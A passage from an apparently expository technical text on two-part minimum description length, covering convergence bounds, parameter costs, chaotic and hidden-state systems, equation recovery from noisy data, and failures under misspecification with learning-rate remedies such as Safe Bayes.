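The first term is the length of Q's description divided by n, the number of observations. The second is the average number of extra bits per observation needed to encode data from P with a code based on Q. Two-part MDL chooses the Q that gives the shortest total code length for the observed data, so on average its code length per observation exceeds that of a code based on P by at most the index. Barron and Cover prove that the index also limits how slowly the selected distribution converges to P.

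Suppose the running example with 10% noise also includes a 300-bit simulator that disagrees with the true one on one step in 20. It loses 0.127 bits per step. The values of the quantity in brackets are below, and the index is the smallest value in each row.

| Observations | Fair coin | 300-bit approximation | True process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.531 | 0.727 | 2.000 |
| 2,000 | 0.531 | 0.277 | 0.500 |
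| 10,000 | 0.531 | 0.157 | 0.100 |

The approximation overtakes the coin after about 740 steps, and P overtakes the approximation after about 5,520. From then on, the index in this small class is K(P)/n. A larger class may contain better approximations, but the index is never above K(P)/n, because P is always an option.

Zhang's inequality gives a similar bound in terms of overlap. If we count K(Q) twice when selecting a hypothesis, the average of -ln(overlap) between P and the selected hypothesis is at most 0.35 times the index, calculated with 2K(Q) in place of K(Q). KL divergence would not work as the error measure here because it is infinite if two-part MDL selects "always 0" when the true process is a fair coin, while overlap is always finite.

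The inequality also covers methods that choose a hypothesis at random after seeing the data. Zhang measures the penalty for such a method by the KL divergence of its final distribution over hypotheses from its initial one. If the initial distribution weights N hypotheses equally, the penalty is ln N when the final distribution puts all its weight on one of them, and lower when it spreads the weight over several.

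### The cost of fitted parameters

So far K(P) has been a fixed number, which requires every constant in the process to have a finite description. A noise rate of 1/10 has a short one, but two-part MDL has to round a rate that is an arbitrary real number, because such a number generally has no finite description.

We can work out how far to round from the cost of an error. With 10% noise and 10,000 observations, the standard error of the estimated noise rate is 0.003. Stating the rate wrongly by one standard error adds about 0.72 bits to the data, whatever the length of the record, while being wrong by ten standard errors adds about 72. It is therefore enough to state the rate to within roughly one standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. There are about √n distinguishable values between 0 and 1, and picking one of them takes (1/2) log2 n bits. For k fitted parameters the cost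 is about

(k/2) log2 n

bits. Each parameter takes 6.6 bits at 10,000 observations and 10 bits at a million.

If the simulator has 100 such parameters in addition to its 1,000 bits of program, and the noise rate is again 10%, it overtakes the fair coin after about 2,970 steps instead of 1,880. The number of bits needed to encode the parameters grows only logarithmically with n, while the gain over the coin grows in proportion to n.

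Some codes never state the parameters. One averages over all their values, and another predicts each observation using parameters estimated from the earlier ones. A third takes the probability of each possible record under the parameters that fit that record best, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, show that all three reach the same code length, up to terms that vanish as the record grows. Leaving the parameters unstated therefore does not remove the bits they add to the code length.

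The logarithm also appears in bounds on the prediction error. Zhang notes that the simplest form of his inequality gives a bound proportional to (ln n)/n for a fixed number of parameters. He needs a more general form to obtain the best rate, 1/n.

### Bounds for any countable class

The calculations above assume the observations are independent. Poland and Hutter also give bounds that hold for every countable class containing P, even when observations depend on earlier ones. They measure the error at each step by adding up the squared differences between the probabilities that P and the method give to each possible next symbol. They then sum the expected errors over the whole infinite sequence.

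Solomonoff proved that the expected total squared error of the Bayes mixture is at most K ln 2. The squared error at each step is at most the KL divergence between the two forecasts, measured in nats. The expected sum of these divergences over a record x equals the expected value of ln[P(x)/Bayes(x)]. This logarithm is at most K ln 2 because of P's weight in the mixture, by the same argument as for noise-free data.

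For K = 1,000 the total is at most 693. With binary observations, a forecast that is wrong by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.02 to the total, so the mixture makes at most 34,657 such forecasts on average. As in the noise-free case, they can come arbitrarily late.

For two-part MDL, the bound is

21 · 2^K,

which for K = 1,000 is about 2 × 10^302. Poland and Hutter first prove a bound for a variant that looks for the best hypothesis separately for each possible next symbol. Let best(x) be the largest value of 2^(-K(Q)) · Q(x) over all hypotheses. The sum best(x0) + best(x1) can exceed best(x), because one hypothesis may be best for the first continuation and another for the second. Added up over all strings x, these excesses come to at most 1. To find the expected error, however, they have to multiply each excess by P(x)/best(x), which can be as large as 2^K. Going from this variant to ordinary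 two-part MDL then adds to the constant in front of 2^K.

The bound also limits losses from decisions based on the forecasts. If the loss from each decision is between 0 and 1, the average excess loss per step, compared with someone who knows P, tends to zero. But the bound on this excess also contains 2^K, and Poland and Hutter accept that a bound this large has little direct practical relevance.

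### Error that persists and error that shrinks

Two examples from Poland and Hutter show that the total error can be exponential in K. The first, which resembles the earlier machine with the 64-bit programs, has 1,024 hypotheses, each with a ten-bit description. The true hypothesis is a sequence of all ones, and each of the other hypotheses switches from ones to zeros at a different step, from step 1 to step 1,023.

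The variant that examines each continuation separately finds a tie at each of these steps and gives both symbols a probability of 1/2. Each step adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 511.5. Ordinary two-part MDL can select any hypothesis that still fits, since they all have the same total description length. If it always picks the one that is about to switch to zeros, it gives the wrong symbol a probability of 1 at 1,023 steps in a row.

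The mixture assigns a probability of 1/1,024 to a 0 at the first step, which rises to 1/2 only at the 1,023rd. The mixture's total squared error is about 1.29.

In the second example, every hypothesis is a coin. The true coin is fair, and the false ones produce a 1 with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, use 2^K coins, each with a K-bit description, and prove that the squared errors in the probability of a 1 add up to at least (2^K - 5)/84. This is about 12 for K = 10, 12,500 for K = 20 and 12.8 million for K = 30. For the mixture, the totals are at most 3.5, 6.9 and 10.4.

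Since all the descriptions have the same length, two-part MDL picks whichever coin best fits the observed share of 1s. After n tosses, that share typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√n). The k-th false coin, whose bias is 2^(-k-1), is therefore a likely choice when n is around 4^k. When selected, it adds a squared error of 4^(-k-1) per toss over on the order of 4^k tosses, so every false coin contributes about the same total error. Each coin from the fifth on contributes more than 1/84.

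The total is large only because there are so many coins, and most of them contribute to it extremely late. After a million tosses, only about the first ten have had much chance of being selected. With K = 10, the last coin has little chance of being selected until around 10^616 tosses.

Poland and Hutter report that the expected squared error after n tosses is at most K/n. For K = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 in the probability of a 1. For K = 1,000, reaching the same bound takes a million tosses.

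The formula for all rivals gives a similar answer. With K = 10, about 94,500 tosses are enough to exclude, with 99% confidence, every coin whose bias is 1/64 or more. Counting the hypothesis's length twice makes no difference here, because it adds the same ten bits to every total.

Poland and Hutter call an error that shrinks like 1/n tolerable in practice, even if its sum is enormous, but regard one that stays large for about 2^K steps as critical. They therefore suggest that total error may be the wrong measure of how fast a method converges.

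In the coin example, the total error also depends more on the false hypotheses than on the true one. It remains exponential even if the fair coin has twice the weight of each other coin, because a huge number of coins have biases extremely close to one half, yet each has a description of only K bits. A code that uses bits for every binary digit of the bias would give those coins long descriptions. Poland and Hutter prove that with such a code the total error is at most a constant times K, and in their simulations it was at most K/2. The total is also small under any code when the class has only a few coins, as in a test between two hypotheses.

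A program that specifies a coin's bias can be much shorter than the bias written out in full. For example, a program can specify a bias of 2^(-1001) using little more than the number 1,001, so coins very close to the true one can have short descriptions. Poland and Hutter leave open whether the total error is still small for every coin whose probability a program can compute.

If the observations aren't independent, the error need not shrink like 1/n. Each toss of a coin provides some evidence against every false hypothesis about its bias, but in the example with the switching sequences, a false hypothesis and the truth make the same predictions until the switch. In that case ρ is 1, and the formula gives no finite number of observations.

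## What do chaos, hidden states and rare events do to the required data?

The estimates so far assume that the true process is a short program plus independent noise. But many real systems are unpredictable even without noise, have a state that the observer never sees directly, or contain mechanisms that rarely act. In such systems, the bits that the true process saves over a simpler rival may build up very slowly, and in some cases it saves none.

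### Unpredictability without noise

A deterministic dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a map, a fixed rule that turns each state into the next. To get a record in symbols, we divide the states into a finite number of cells and note which cell the system is in at each step. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow exponentially. If they double at every step, an error in the starting state of one millionth of the range grows to the size of the whole range in about 20 steps, even if the observer knows the map exactly.

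A program that prints a long record must therefore contain the starting state in great detail, and each further step requires more. Brudno's theorem, from 1983, gives the amount. Let C(n) be the length of the shortest program that prints the first n symbols. If the system is ergodic, then for almost every starting state

C(n)/n → h,

where h is the entropy rate of the symbols. Saussol, Troubetzkoy and Vaienti, in *Recurrence, dimensions and Lyapunov exponents*, explain that Brudno proved this for the upper limit of the ratio and that White later showed the lower limit to be the same. According to *Quantum entropy and complexity* (2017), the rate does not depend on whether the programs are self-delimiting.

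The theorem holds even if no program can compute the map. Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas (2008), in *Effective symbolic dynamics, random points, statistical behavior, complexity and entropy*, attribute this to the compactness of the state space, which leaves only finitely many distinguishable states at any precision. Without compactness, the complexity of a trajectory can be unrelated to the dynamics. They also specify which starting states "almost every" includes. If a program can compute both the map and the long-run distribution of states, the theorem holds for every starting state that passes all computable tests of randomness.

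The guarantees for noise-free data therefore do not cover chaotic systems. They require a finite program that prints the whole infinite record, and no such program exists for a typical starting state. The true process has to be a probability distribution over records, with the randomness coming from the starting state. The rate h then corresponds to the 0.469 bits per step needed to encode the flips in the running example.

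### A map that looks like a coin

The logistic map is a standard example of chaos. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1, and the next state is

r · x · (1 - x),

where r is now a parameter of the map. At r = 4, the state wanders over the whole interval, spending about a fifth of its time below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. Suppose we record only whether x is above one half (1) or below it (0).

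To find the probabilities of the records, write x as sin²(πu/2), with u between 0 and 1. By the double-angle formula, the map takes u to 2u if u is at most one half, and to 2 - 2u otherwise. x is above one half exactly when u is. In the long run, u is uniformly distributed, so suppose that it starts that way. The first symbol is then 0 or 1 with equal probability. Given that symbol, u is uniform on the corresponding half of the interval. The map stretches either half over the whole interval, so the next u is uniform again, whatever the first symbol was. The second symbol is therefore also fair and independent of the first. The same argument applies to each later symbol, so every record of n symbols has a probability of exactly 2^(-n), as for tosses of a fair coin.

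An observer could describe such a record in three ways:

- as tosses of a fair coin, which takes a few bits for the hypothesis and n for the data;
- as the logistic map with a random starting state, which assigns the same probabilities but takes more bits to describe;
- as the logistic map with a particular starting state, which predicts every symbol but needs about n bits to state u precisely enough.

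The coin has the shortest total code length at every n. Its KL divergence from the true process is zero, so more data never favour the map. Two-part MDL identifies the true distribution over records and predicts as well as possible from such records, but you can't tell from the selected program that the symbols came from a logistic map.

Starting states with short descriptions are an exception. If x starts at exactly 0.4, a short program can compute the entire record, which begins 0101100001. A 100-bit program would describe the record in fewer bits than the coin model after about 100 steps. Only countably many starting states are like this, so a randomly chosen one has zero probability of being among them.

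A finer record also makes the map easier to identify. Dividing the interval at u = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 (x = 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854) gives four cells, each with its own symbol. A model that treats the symbols as independent needs two bits per step. Under the map, each cell leads to only two of the four cells, so the record takes one bit per step after the first. If the map takes 100 bits more to describe than the independent model, its total description becomes the shorter one after about 100 steps. With 1,024 cells of equal width in u, the independent model needs ten bits per step and the map still needs one, so this happens after about 11 steps. With four cells, a small table of the allowed transitions predicts as well as the map, and the selected program may contain only the table. With 1,024 cells, the table is long, and the map's formula is a much shorter way to compute it.

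If the observer records the states exactly, each pair of successive states is a point on the graph of the map. *Statistical Inference for Dynamical Systems* (McGoff, Mukherjee and Pillai, 2012) describes a result for piecewise linear maps. If the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every state, joining neighbouring points with straight lines eventually gives the map's exact value at almost every state.

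The review also reports that every value of r between 0 and 4 has values arbitrarily close to it at which the logistic map's trajectory settles into a repeating cycle. A long record of such a trajectory takes almost no bits per step to encode. Records from two logistic maps with nearly equal r can therefore take very different numbers of bits.

### Mechanisms that rarely act

The selected model includes a mechanism only once the mechanism has saved more bits than its description takes. Suppose a system faces a two-way choice once every million steps on average, and a 50-bit mechanism determines the outcome. A model without the mechanism treats the choice as a fair coin toss and uses one bit to encode it. The mechanism therefore saves an average of one bit per million steps, and by the formula for a single simpler rival, it takes about 50 million steps to offset the length of its description.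 Because the number of choices in a record varies by chance, 99% confidence requires about 70 million steps.

Until then, two-part MDL selects the model without the mechanism, which has needed fewer than 50 extra bits to encode the entire record. This is a small error in code length, but it may matter a great deal to someone who cares about the outcome of that one choice, because code length measures how surprising an event was, not how serious its consequences were.

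The amount of data needed to recover a mechanism depends on how many bits it saves per event as well as on how rare the event is. If an event happens once in a million steps on average, a model that uses only this rate needs about 20 bits to encode each occurrence and another 1.4 for the steps between occurrences. A mechanism that predicts exactly when the event will occur saves all of these bits. If the mechanism takes 50 bits to describe, it shortens the total description after two or three events.

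| What the 50-bit mechanism determines | Bits saved each time | Steps before it pays for itself, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A two-way choice at every step | 1 | 50 |
| A two-way choice once in 10,000 steps | 1 | 500,000 |
| A two-way choice once in a million steps | 1 | 50 million |
| The exact time of an event that happens once in a million steps | 21.4 | 2.3 million |

The length that matters is the number of bits the mechanism adds to the rest of the program. If the mechanism reuses routines the program already contains, it may add 10 bits instead of 50, which makes the wait a fifth as long. An experimenter who can bring about the rare choice at will needs only about 50 trials, for the same reason that random sampling shortened the wait for a late switch in noise-free data.

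### Slow changes

Part of a system's behaviour can also go unobserved because the system changes slowly. Suppose a system stays in each of several regimes for 10,000 steps on average. A description of the second regime saves nothing while the system is still in the first. If the description takes 200 bits and saves a tenth of a bit per step, the savings match its length 2,000 steps after the switch, so most of the wait is for the switch. The first regime has a 1% chance of lasting more than 46,000 steps, and no method can learn about the second regime from a record that ends before the switch.

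Learning what governs the switches takes even longer. If a 50-bit mechanism determines which of two regimes comes next, it saves one bit per switch, so it needs about 50 switches to offset its own length. The record contains only about 100 switches per million steps, so this takes about 500,000 steps, as in the second row of the table. Formulas that treat a million steps as a million independent observations therefore greatly underestimate the data needed to learn anything that depends on the switches.

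Proofs about dependent data therefore need a condition on how quickly a system's dependence on its past fades. In *Consistency of maximum likelihood estimation for some dynamical systems*, McGoff, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) study deterministic systems observed with noise. They require that, when blocks of observations are separated by a fixed gap, the probability of a series of blocks is at most a bounded factor per block larger than if the blocks were independent. They also require that the data can rule out every wrong parameter value exponentially fast. For each wrong value, there must be events whose probability shrinks exponentially under that value but not under the true one.

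Under these and some milder conditions, maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that give the data the highest probability, converges to the true parameters or to others that produce the same distribution of observations. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes.

### Unknown starting states

In a system that is not chaotic, a hidden starting state adds a fixed number of bits to the description. Suppose the simulator in the running example also had ten hidden starting quantities, each taking 20 bits to state. At 10% noise, these 200 bits would make the simulator overtake the fair coin about 380 steps later. In a chaotic system, a longer record requires a more precise starting state, so the number of added bits grows with every step.

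An observer can average the data's probability over all possible starting states instead of specifying one, as McGoff et al. do in their consistency theorem. The data still take extra bits to encode, because a long record has a low average probability when only a tiny share of starting states would produce it.

Searching for the best starting state is also hard in practice. Mark Berliner found that for chaotic systems the likelihood is extremely jagged as a function of the starting state. McGoff and colleagues plot the sum of squared errors for the logistic map with r = 4, a true starting state of 0.4 and only 20 observations. The 20th observation comes from applying the map 19 times, and the result rises from 0 to 1 and back 262,144 times as the starting state goes from 0 to 1.

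Some methods avoid the search by using each noisy observation to predict the next one and choosing the r that gives the smallest squared errors. This treats the current observation as if it were the exact state. For the logistic map with r = 4 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate converges to about 3.38 instead of 4. Patrick McSharry and Leonard Smith proved that this method is biased for the logistic map even with infinitely many observations.

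An observer who sees only one measured quantity of a larger state can use several successive measurements in place of the missing quantities. Floris Takens proved that, under fairly general conditions, more than 2d successive measurements determine a d-dimensional state, so seven are enough for a three-dimensional state. The observer can then reconstruct the system up to a smooth change of coordinates. The theorem assumes noise-free measurements that vary smoothly with the state, so it does not apply to a record of whether x is above or below one half.

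### When can we separate a chaotic signal from noise?

Denoising means recovering the clean trajectory from noisy measurements. In the running example, a short program generates the clean sequence, which greatly limits what that sequence can be. A chaotic trajectory can start from any of a continuum of states, and whether denoising is possible depends on the size of the noise.

Lalley and Nobel (2002), in *Denoising Deterministic Time Series*, consider invertible maps for which any two different trajectories are, at some time in the past or future, more than a distance Δ apart. Each observation is the true state plus independent noise with mean zero. If the noise never exceeds Δ/5, the following procedure recovers the trajectory without knowledge of the map:

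1. Take the observation at some time, together with the k observations before it and the k after it.
2. Find all the other times at which the same window of observations looks similar, with every entry within 3Δ/5 of its counterpart.
3. Average the middle observations of all these windows.

When two windows match this closely, their true states differ by at most Δ at every step, because noise shifts each measurement by at most Δ/5. Two trajectories that stay this close throughout a long window must be very close in the middle of it. The procedure therefore averages many noisy measurements of almost the same state, and the noise cancels. As the record grows, the average error goes to zero with probability one, provided that k also grows but more slowly than log n.

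The length of record the procedure needs grows exponentially with the length of the window, so doubling the window roughly squares the record. In a system with an entropy of one bit per step, for example, a particular window of 21 steps recurs about once in two million steps, and one of 41 steps about once in two trillion.

By contrast, Lalley (1999) proved in *Beneath the noise, chaos* that no method can consistently recover the signal from a broad class of chaotic systems when the noise is Gaussian, however small. Lalley and Nobel extend this result to other kinds of noise, including bounded noise that can reach at least one and a half times the diameter of the state space. Their two theorems do not cover bounded noise of intermediate size.

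The obstacle is that many chaotic systems contain pairs of trajectories that approach each other in both the distant past and the distant future, fast enough that the distances between them have a finite sum over all time. Suppose two trajectories are 1 apart at time zero, 1/2 apart one step earlier and later, 1/4 apart two steps away, and so on, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test using only the observation at time zero picks the wrong one 31% of the time. With the entire infinite record, the best test is still wrong 26% of the time. The test already uses the map and the two possible trajectories, so knowing them does not reduce this error.

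A method can sometimes recover the law that governs a system even when it cannot recover the states. Lalley and Nobel raised this possibility without pursuing it. McGoff and colleagues later confirmed it for some chaotic systems with Gaussian noise, where no method can consistently recover the trajectory but maximum likelihood finds the correct parameters. Two trajectories may differ noticeably at only a few steps, but the predictions of two different laws differ throughout the record, so the evidence distinguishing the laws grows as the record gets longer.

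### An experiment on recovering equations

Theorems about eventual success do not show what happens with a few hundred noisy measurements. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a search by description length would find the structure of the true equation in this setting, ignoring the values of its constants. The equations were built from a small number of basic functions, such as addition, multiplication and sines.

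They drew two equations at random from a prior distribution over equations, which they had fitted to how often each operation appears in a collection of real equations. For each equation, they picked two inputs, x1 and x2, uniformly between -2 and 2, computed the output and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The datasets had N = 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 points, with 40 datasets for each noise level.

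The description length of an equation m was

B(m)/2 - ln p(m),

measured in nats, each of which is 1.44 bits. The term p(m) is the prior probability of the equation. B(m) is the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how badly the equation fits with its best constants and adds a charge of ln N for each constant and for the noise level. Half of that charge is the usual cost of a fitted parameter.

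Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues used a program called the Bayesian machine scientist to search for equations with short descriptions. The program represents each equation as a tree and repeatedly proposes a change, such as swapping an operation, adding a term or replacing a branch. It accepts or rejects each change at random, with probabilities set so that it visits equations in proportion to their posterior probability. It receives only the data and has to estimate the noise level. The researchers counted the true equation as learnable from a dataset if none of the equations visited had a shorter description. The search can miss an equation with a shorter description, so the success rates are upper limits.

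For the first equation with 100 points, the true equation had the shortest description in every dataset when the noise level s was below about 0.6. Above that level, other equations had shorter descriptions in some datasets, and above 2 they did in virtually all of them. The program visited almost no trivial equations, such as a constant, when s was below 2, but beyond about 3 most of the equations it visited were trivial or nearly so. The share of datasets from which the true equation could be learned thus fell abruptly as noise increased, and the drop came at higher noise levels when there were more points.

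### Where the transition comes from

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues explain the transition as a contest between the true equation and a constant. Let Δ now be the number of nats by which the true equation's own description exceeds the constant's, let k be its number of fitted constants, and let v be the variance of its output over the range of inputs. The constant has to treat this variation as extra noise. Compared with the constant, the true equation saves (1/2) ln(1 + v/s²) nats per point on average, and its description, including the fitted constants, costs Δ + ((k - 1)/2) ln N more. The two totals are equal when

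s² = v / (e^((2Δ + (k - 1) ln N)/N) - 1).

For large N this is approximately

s² = v · N / (2Δ + (k - 1) ln N).

This is the earlier formula for a single simpler rival, solved for the noise level instead of the number of observations. If we ignore the logarithm, which grows slowly, tolerating twice the noise requires four times as many observations.

For example, suppose an equation has v = 1, three fitted constants and a description 20 nats (29 bits) longer than the constant model's. Comparing the two models then gives the following limits.

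| Number of points | Noise level at which a constant becomes the shorter description |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 2.68 |
| 1,600 | 5.36 |

The formula gives only an upper limit on the noise level at the transition, since an equation of intermediate complexity may beat the true one at a lower noise level. In the experiment, another equation did have a shorter description than both the true equation and the constant near the transition, especially in small datasets. The formula still predicted the transition well. When Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues divided each noise level by the predicted limit, the results for both equations and all dataset sizes fell on nearly the same curve.

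They conclude that beyond the transition no method can learn the true equation from the data alone. That conclusion depends on the prior. A scientist who has other reasons to expect a particular kind of equation can give it a shorter description, which lowers Δ and moves the transition to a higher noise level. The limit also grows without bound as N increases, so with enough data the true equation can be learned at any given noise level.

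Prediction follows a different pattern from recovery. The selected equation's error on new data was as low as the noise allows when the noise level was well below or well above the transition. At the low noise levels the selected equation was the true one, and at the high levels the noise was so large that the difference between the true equation and a constant hardly affected the total error. Predictions were worst, relative to the noise, near the transition. Neural networks with four hidden layers of ten units each, trained for comparison, also predicted well when the noise was high, but as the noise fell, their error stopped improving at a level set by how well they could interpolate between the data points.

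The experiment used independent points, which are easier to learn from than a single trajectory. For trajectories, *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* reports that in many important problems no algorithm can succeed by taking a single limit, whether of the amount of data, the complexity of the model or the length of the simulation. Estimating the average energy of an ergodic system is easier, because a running average converges as the data accumulate.

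Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss had earlier proved a broadly similar limit. McGoff and colleagues report that no procedure can consistently estimate every stationary ergodic process, although one exists for the Bernoulli processes, which are equivalent to a sequence of independent draws after a suitable recoding. This does not contradict the theorem that two-part MDL identifies any stationary ergodic process in its hypothesis class, because that class is countable and therefore leaves out almost all of the uncountably many such processes.

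## What if the true process is not among the hypotheses?

The guarantees for two-part MDL assume that the true process, P, is in the hypothesis class. If it isn't, the effect depends on what the class contains instead. It may contain hypotheses as close to P as we like, or none closer than some fixed distance. It may also contain the right mechanism, but only with a wrong description of the noise.

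### Constants that no program can compute

Suppose that P is a coin that produces a 1 with probability p, where p is a real number that no program can compute, as is true of almost all real numbers. The class of coins with rational probabilities doesn't contain P, but it does contain coins arbitrarily close to P.

Let a be the share of 1s in a record of n tosses. Poland and Hutter observe that two-part MDL then selects the probability q that minimises

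K(q) + n · KL(a‖q),

where KL(a‖q) is the KL divergence between coins with these probabilities. For any fixed q, the description length per toss, K(q)/n, shrinks to zero as n grows, while a approaches p. In the limit, the selected coin is therefore at least as close to P as any given rational coin, so its probability of a 1 converges to p.

MDL never settles on one coin, because it eventually replaces every rational coin with a closer one. Its forecasts for the next toss converge to P's, but its forecasts for the whole future do not. P and the selected coin have different long-run shares of 1s, so the total variation distance between them is always 1. This matters little to an observer who only wants to predict the next few tosses. Still, Hutter calls it an exaggeration to say that MDL works when P is outside the class, and says that P must at least be close to some hypothesis.

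### When nothing in the class is close

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example with only two hypotheses, coins that produce a 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8. If the true probability is 0.6, the 0.8 coin is the better hypothesis, because its KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.15 bits, compared with 0.55 for the 0.2 coin. Encoding the data with the 0.8 coin therefore saves 0.4 bits per toss on average, so the shortest description eventually uses that coin.

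However, the 0.2 coin is much more likely to lead by chance than it would be if the 0.8 coin were the truth. It leads whenever there are fewer 1s than 0s, which has a probability of about 6% after 50 tosses. If the true probability of a 1 were 0.8, the chance of this would be less than one in a million.

This extra luck undermines the proof that two-part MDL identifies P in an infinite class, which needs the ratio Q(x)/P(x) to be at most 1 on average. If P is missing, we have to compare Q with the best available hypothesis instead, and the average of that ratio can exceed 1. In the example, a 1 divides the ratio of the worse coin to the better one by 4, and a 0 multiplies it by 4. The average factor per toss is

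0.6 · (1/4) + 0.4 · 4 = 1.75.

With only two hypotheses, this only delays the right choice. An infinite class may contain so many rivals that, however long the record is, some of them win by chance.

### The right simulator with the wrong noise

A wrong description of the noise can have the same effect. Suppose the noise in the running example affects only every second step, flipping the bit with probability 1/5. The overall flip rate is still 1/10. The class pairs each simulator with a constant noise rate, so encoding the record with the right simulator still takes 0.469 bits per step.

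A program that prints the record exactly needs to specify flips only at the noisy steps, which takes 0.722 bits per noisy step, or 0.361 bits per step overall. For 10,000 steps, the program's total is about 4,610 bits, compared with 5,690 for the right simulator at a constant noise rate. The difference grows with the length of the record, so two-part MDL never returns to the right simulator and keeps selecting programs that encode some of the noise as part of the mechanism.

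Adding the correct noise pattern to the class solves the problem. The right simulator then also takes only 0.361 bits per step, and the usual guarantee applies.

### Easy and hard examples

Grünwald and Langford (2004) proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that a failure of this kind can last forever when the examples are independent. In their construction, each example has a label, 0 or 1, and an endless list of binary features. Each feature has one rule, which predicts that the label equals the feature's value. One rule has an error rate of, say, 20%, and all the others have 30%.

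Forty percent of the examples are easy, and the rest are hard. Every bad rule is right on all the easy examples. On the hard ones, each bad rule's answer is an independent coin toss. The good rule is wrong 20% of the time on both kinds.

Here, the data term in two-part MDL is the number of bits needed to specify which labels a rule gets wrong. With 1,000 examples, specifying the good rule's errors takes about 722 bits. A given bad rule gets all 600 or so hard examples right with probability about 2^(-600). Among somewhat more than the first 2^600 bad rules, at least one therefore very likely makes no errors. Specifying that rule's index takes only a little over 600 bits, so two-part MDL selects it over the good rule.

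The lucky rule soon fails on new hard examples, but by then another bad rule fits the longer record. With 10,000 examples, the total is about 6,000 bits for the bad rule and 7,220 for the good one. More data therefore increase the good rule's disadvantage, and the selected rule continues to mislabel 30% of new examples. The same argument works whenever the bad rules' error rate is below H(μ)/2, where μ is the good rule's error rate and H(μ) is the entropy of a coin flip with that probability. For a good rule with 20% error, the limit is 36%.

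The false assumption is that the good rule is equally likely to be wrong on every example. In a variant by Grünwald and Langford, the good rule is always right on easy examples and wrong on a third of the hard ones. No other rule could do better, so the mechanism is correct and only the noise model is wrong. If the code used separate error rates for easy and hard examples, the good rule's errors would take about 551 bits per 1,000 examples, and the good rule would beat the lucky ones.

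The Bayes mixture can fail too. Grünwald and Langford bias the coin tosses on hard examples slightly towards the wrong answer, so that a vote among the bad rules doesn't help. They also prove a limit on how often the mixture can be wrong. Each time it predicts the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to its code length. If the best rule has error rate μ, the mixture's total code length over n examples is at most about n · H(μ), where H is the binary entropy in bits, so it makes at most about that many errors. For example, if the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, the mixture is wrong at most about 29% of the time on average.

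The construction also requires a code that uses little more than log2 k bits for the k-th rule. If the code uses 2 log2 k bits, the lucky rule in the example needs about 1,200 bits and loses. The argument then works only for smaller error rates. A good rule with 5% error can still lose to rules with up to about 7% error.

### Giving the data less weight

One remedy is to weaken the influence of the data by raising each probability Q(x) to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. Two-part MDL then minimises K(Q) - η log2 Q(x). This is equivalent to multiplying K(Q) by λ = 1/η and leaving the data term unchanged, so doubling K(Q), as discussed earlier, corresponds to a learning rate of 1/2.

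The example with two coins shows why this helps. The average factor per toss becomes

0.6 · 4^(-η) + 0.4 · 4^η,

which is at most 1 if η is at most 0.29. With such a learning rate, a rival that is j bits longer than the best hypothesis again has a probability of at most 2^(-j) of being ahead at any given length of record. But the right learning rate depends on the truth. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.8, no reduction is necessary, while at 0.51 η must be below 0.03.

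Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, worked out the worst possible result for each λ when the examples are independent. Consider a bad rule with a true error rate of q. The probability that it is wrong on only a share p of the sample is about 2^(-n · KL(p‖q)), so finding and stating such a lucky rule takes about n · KL(p‖q) bits. Its total per example is then

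λ · KL(p‖q) + H(p).

If the best rule has an error rate of L, its total approaches H(L) per example. A lucky rule is chosen over it if the lucky rule's total is smaller for some sample error rate p. The worst-case limiting error is the value of q at which the smallest such total equals H(L). For λ up to 1, the lucky rules with the smallest total fit the sample perfectly, and the limit is 1 - 2^(-H(L)/λ). For larger λ, they make some errors on the sample, but fewer than the best rule.

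| Weight of description length, λ | Worst limiting error if the best rule has 10% error | Worst limiting error if the best rule has 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 27.8% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 12.2% | 22.4% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 21.2% |

Doubling the weight therefore removes much of the excess error, but no fixed weight removes all of it. At λ = 2, the selected rule can be wrong on about 4% of the sample and 16.6% of new examples, even though a rule with 10% error is available.

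The excess disappears if λ grows with the number of examples, n, but more slowly than n/log n. Zhu and Srebro's bound on the excess is smallest when λ is √(n/(K + log2 n)), where K is the length of the best rule. For a 1,000-bit rule, this λ is about 3 with 10,000 examples and 31 with a million. A λ above 10n is too large, because a slightly shorter rule can then be selected no matter how badly it fits.

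These are worst cases over all codes and all sources of data, and a particular code may do much better. If the noise flips each label independently with the same probability, ordinary two-part MDL eventually reaches the best rule's error. But Zhu and Srebro note that even then, no single sample size is large enough for every code and every source. When the best rule has 10% error, the guarantee that holds uniformly over all codes and sources has a limit above 10%, though no higher than 18%.

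### Choosing the learning rate from the data

The right learning rate depends on the unknown truth, so Grünwald proposed a method called Safe Bayes to estimate the rate. The method goes through the data in order for each of several learning rates η. Before each observation, it weights each hypothesis Q by 2^(-K(Q)) · Q(x)^η, or more generally by the prior times Q(x)^η, where x is the data seen so far. It then records the average number of bits the next observation would take if one drew a single hypothesis at random with these weights and used it for the forecast. Safe Bayes selects the learning rate with the smallest total number of bits.

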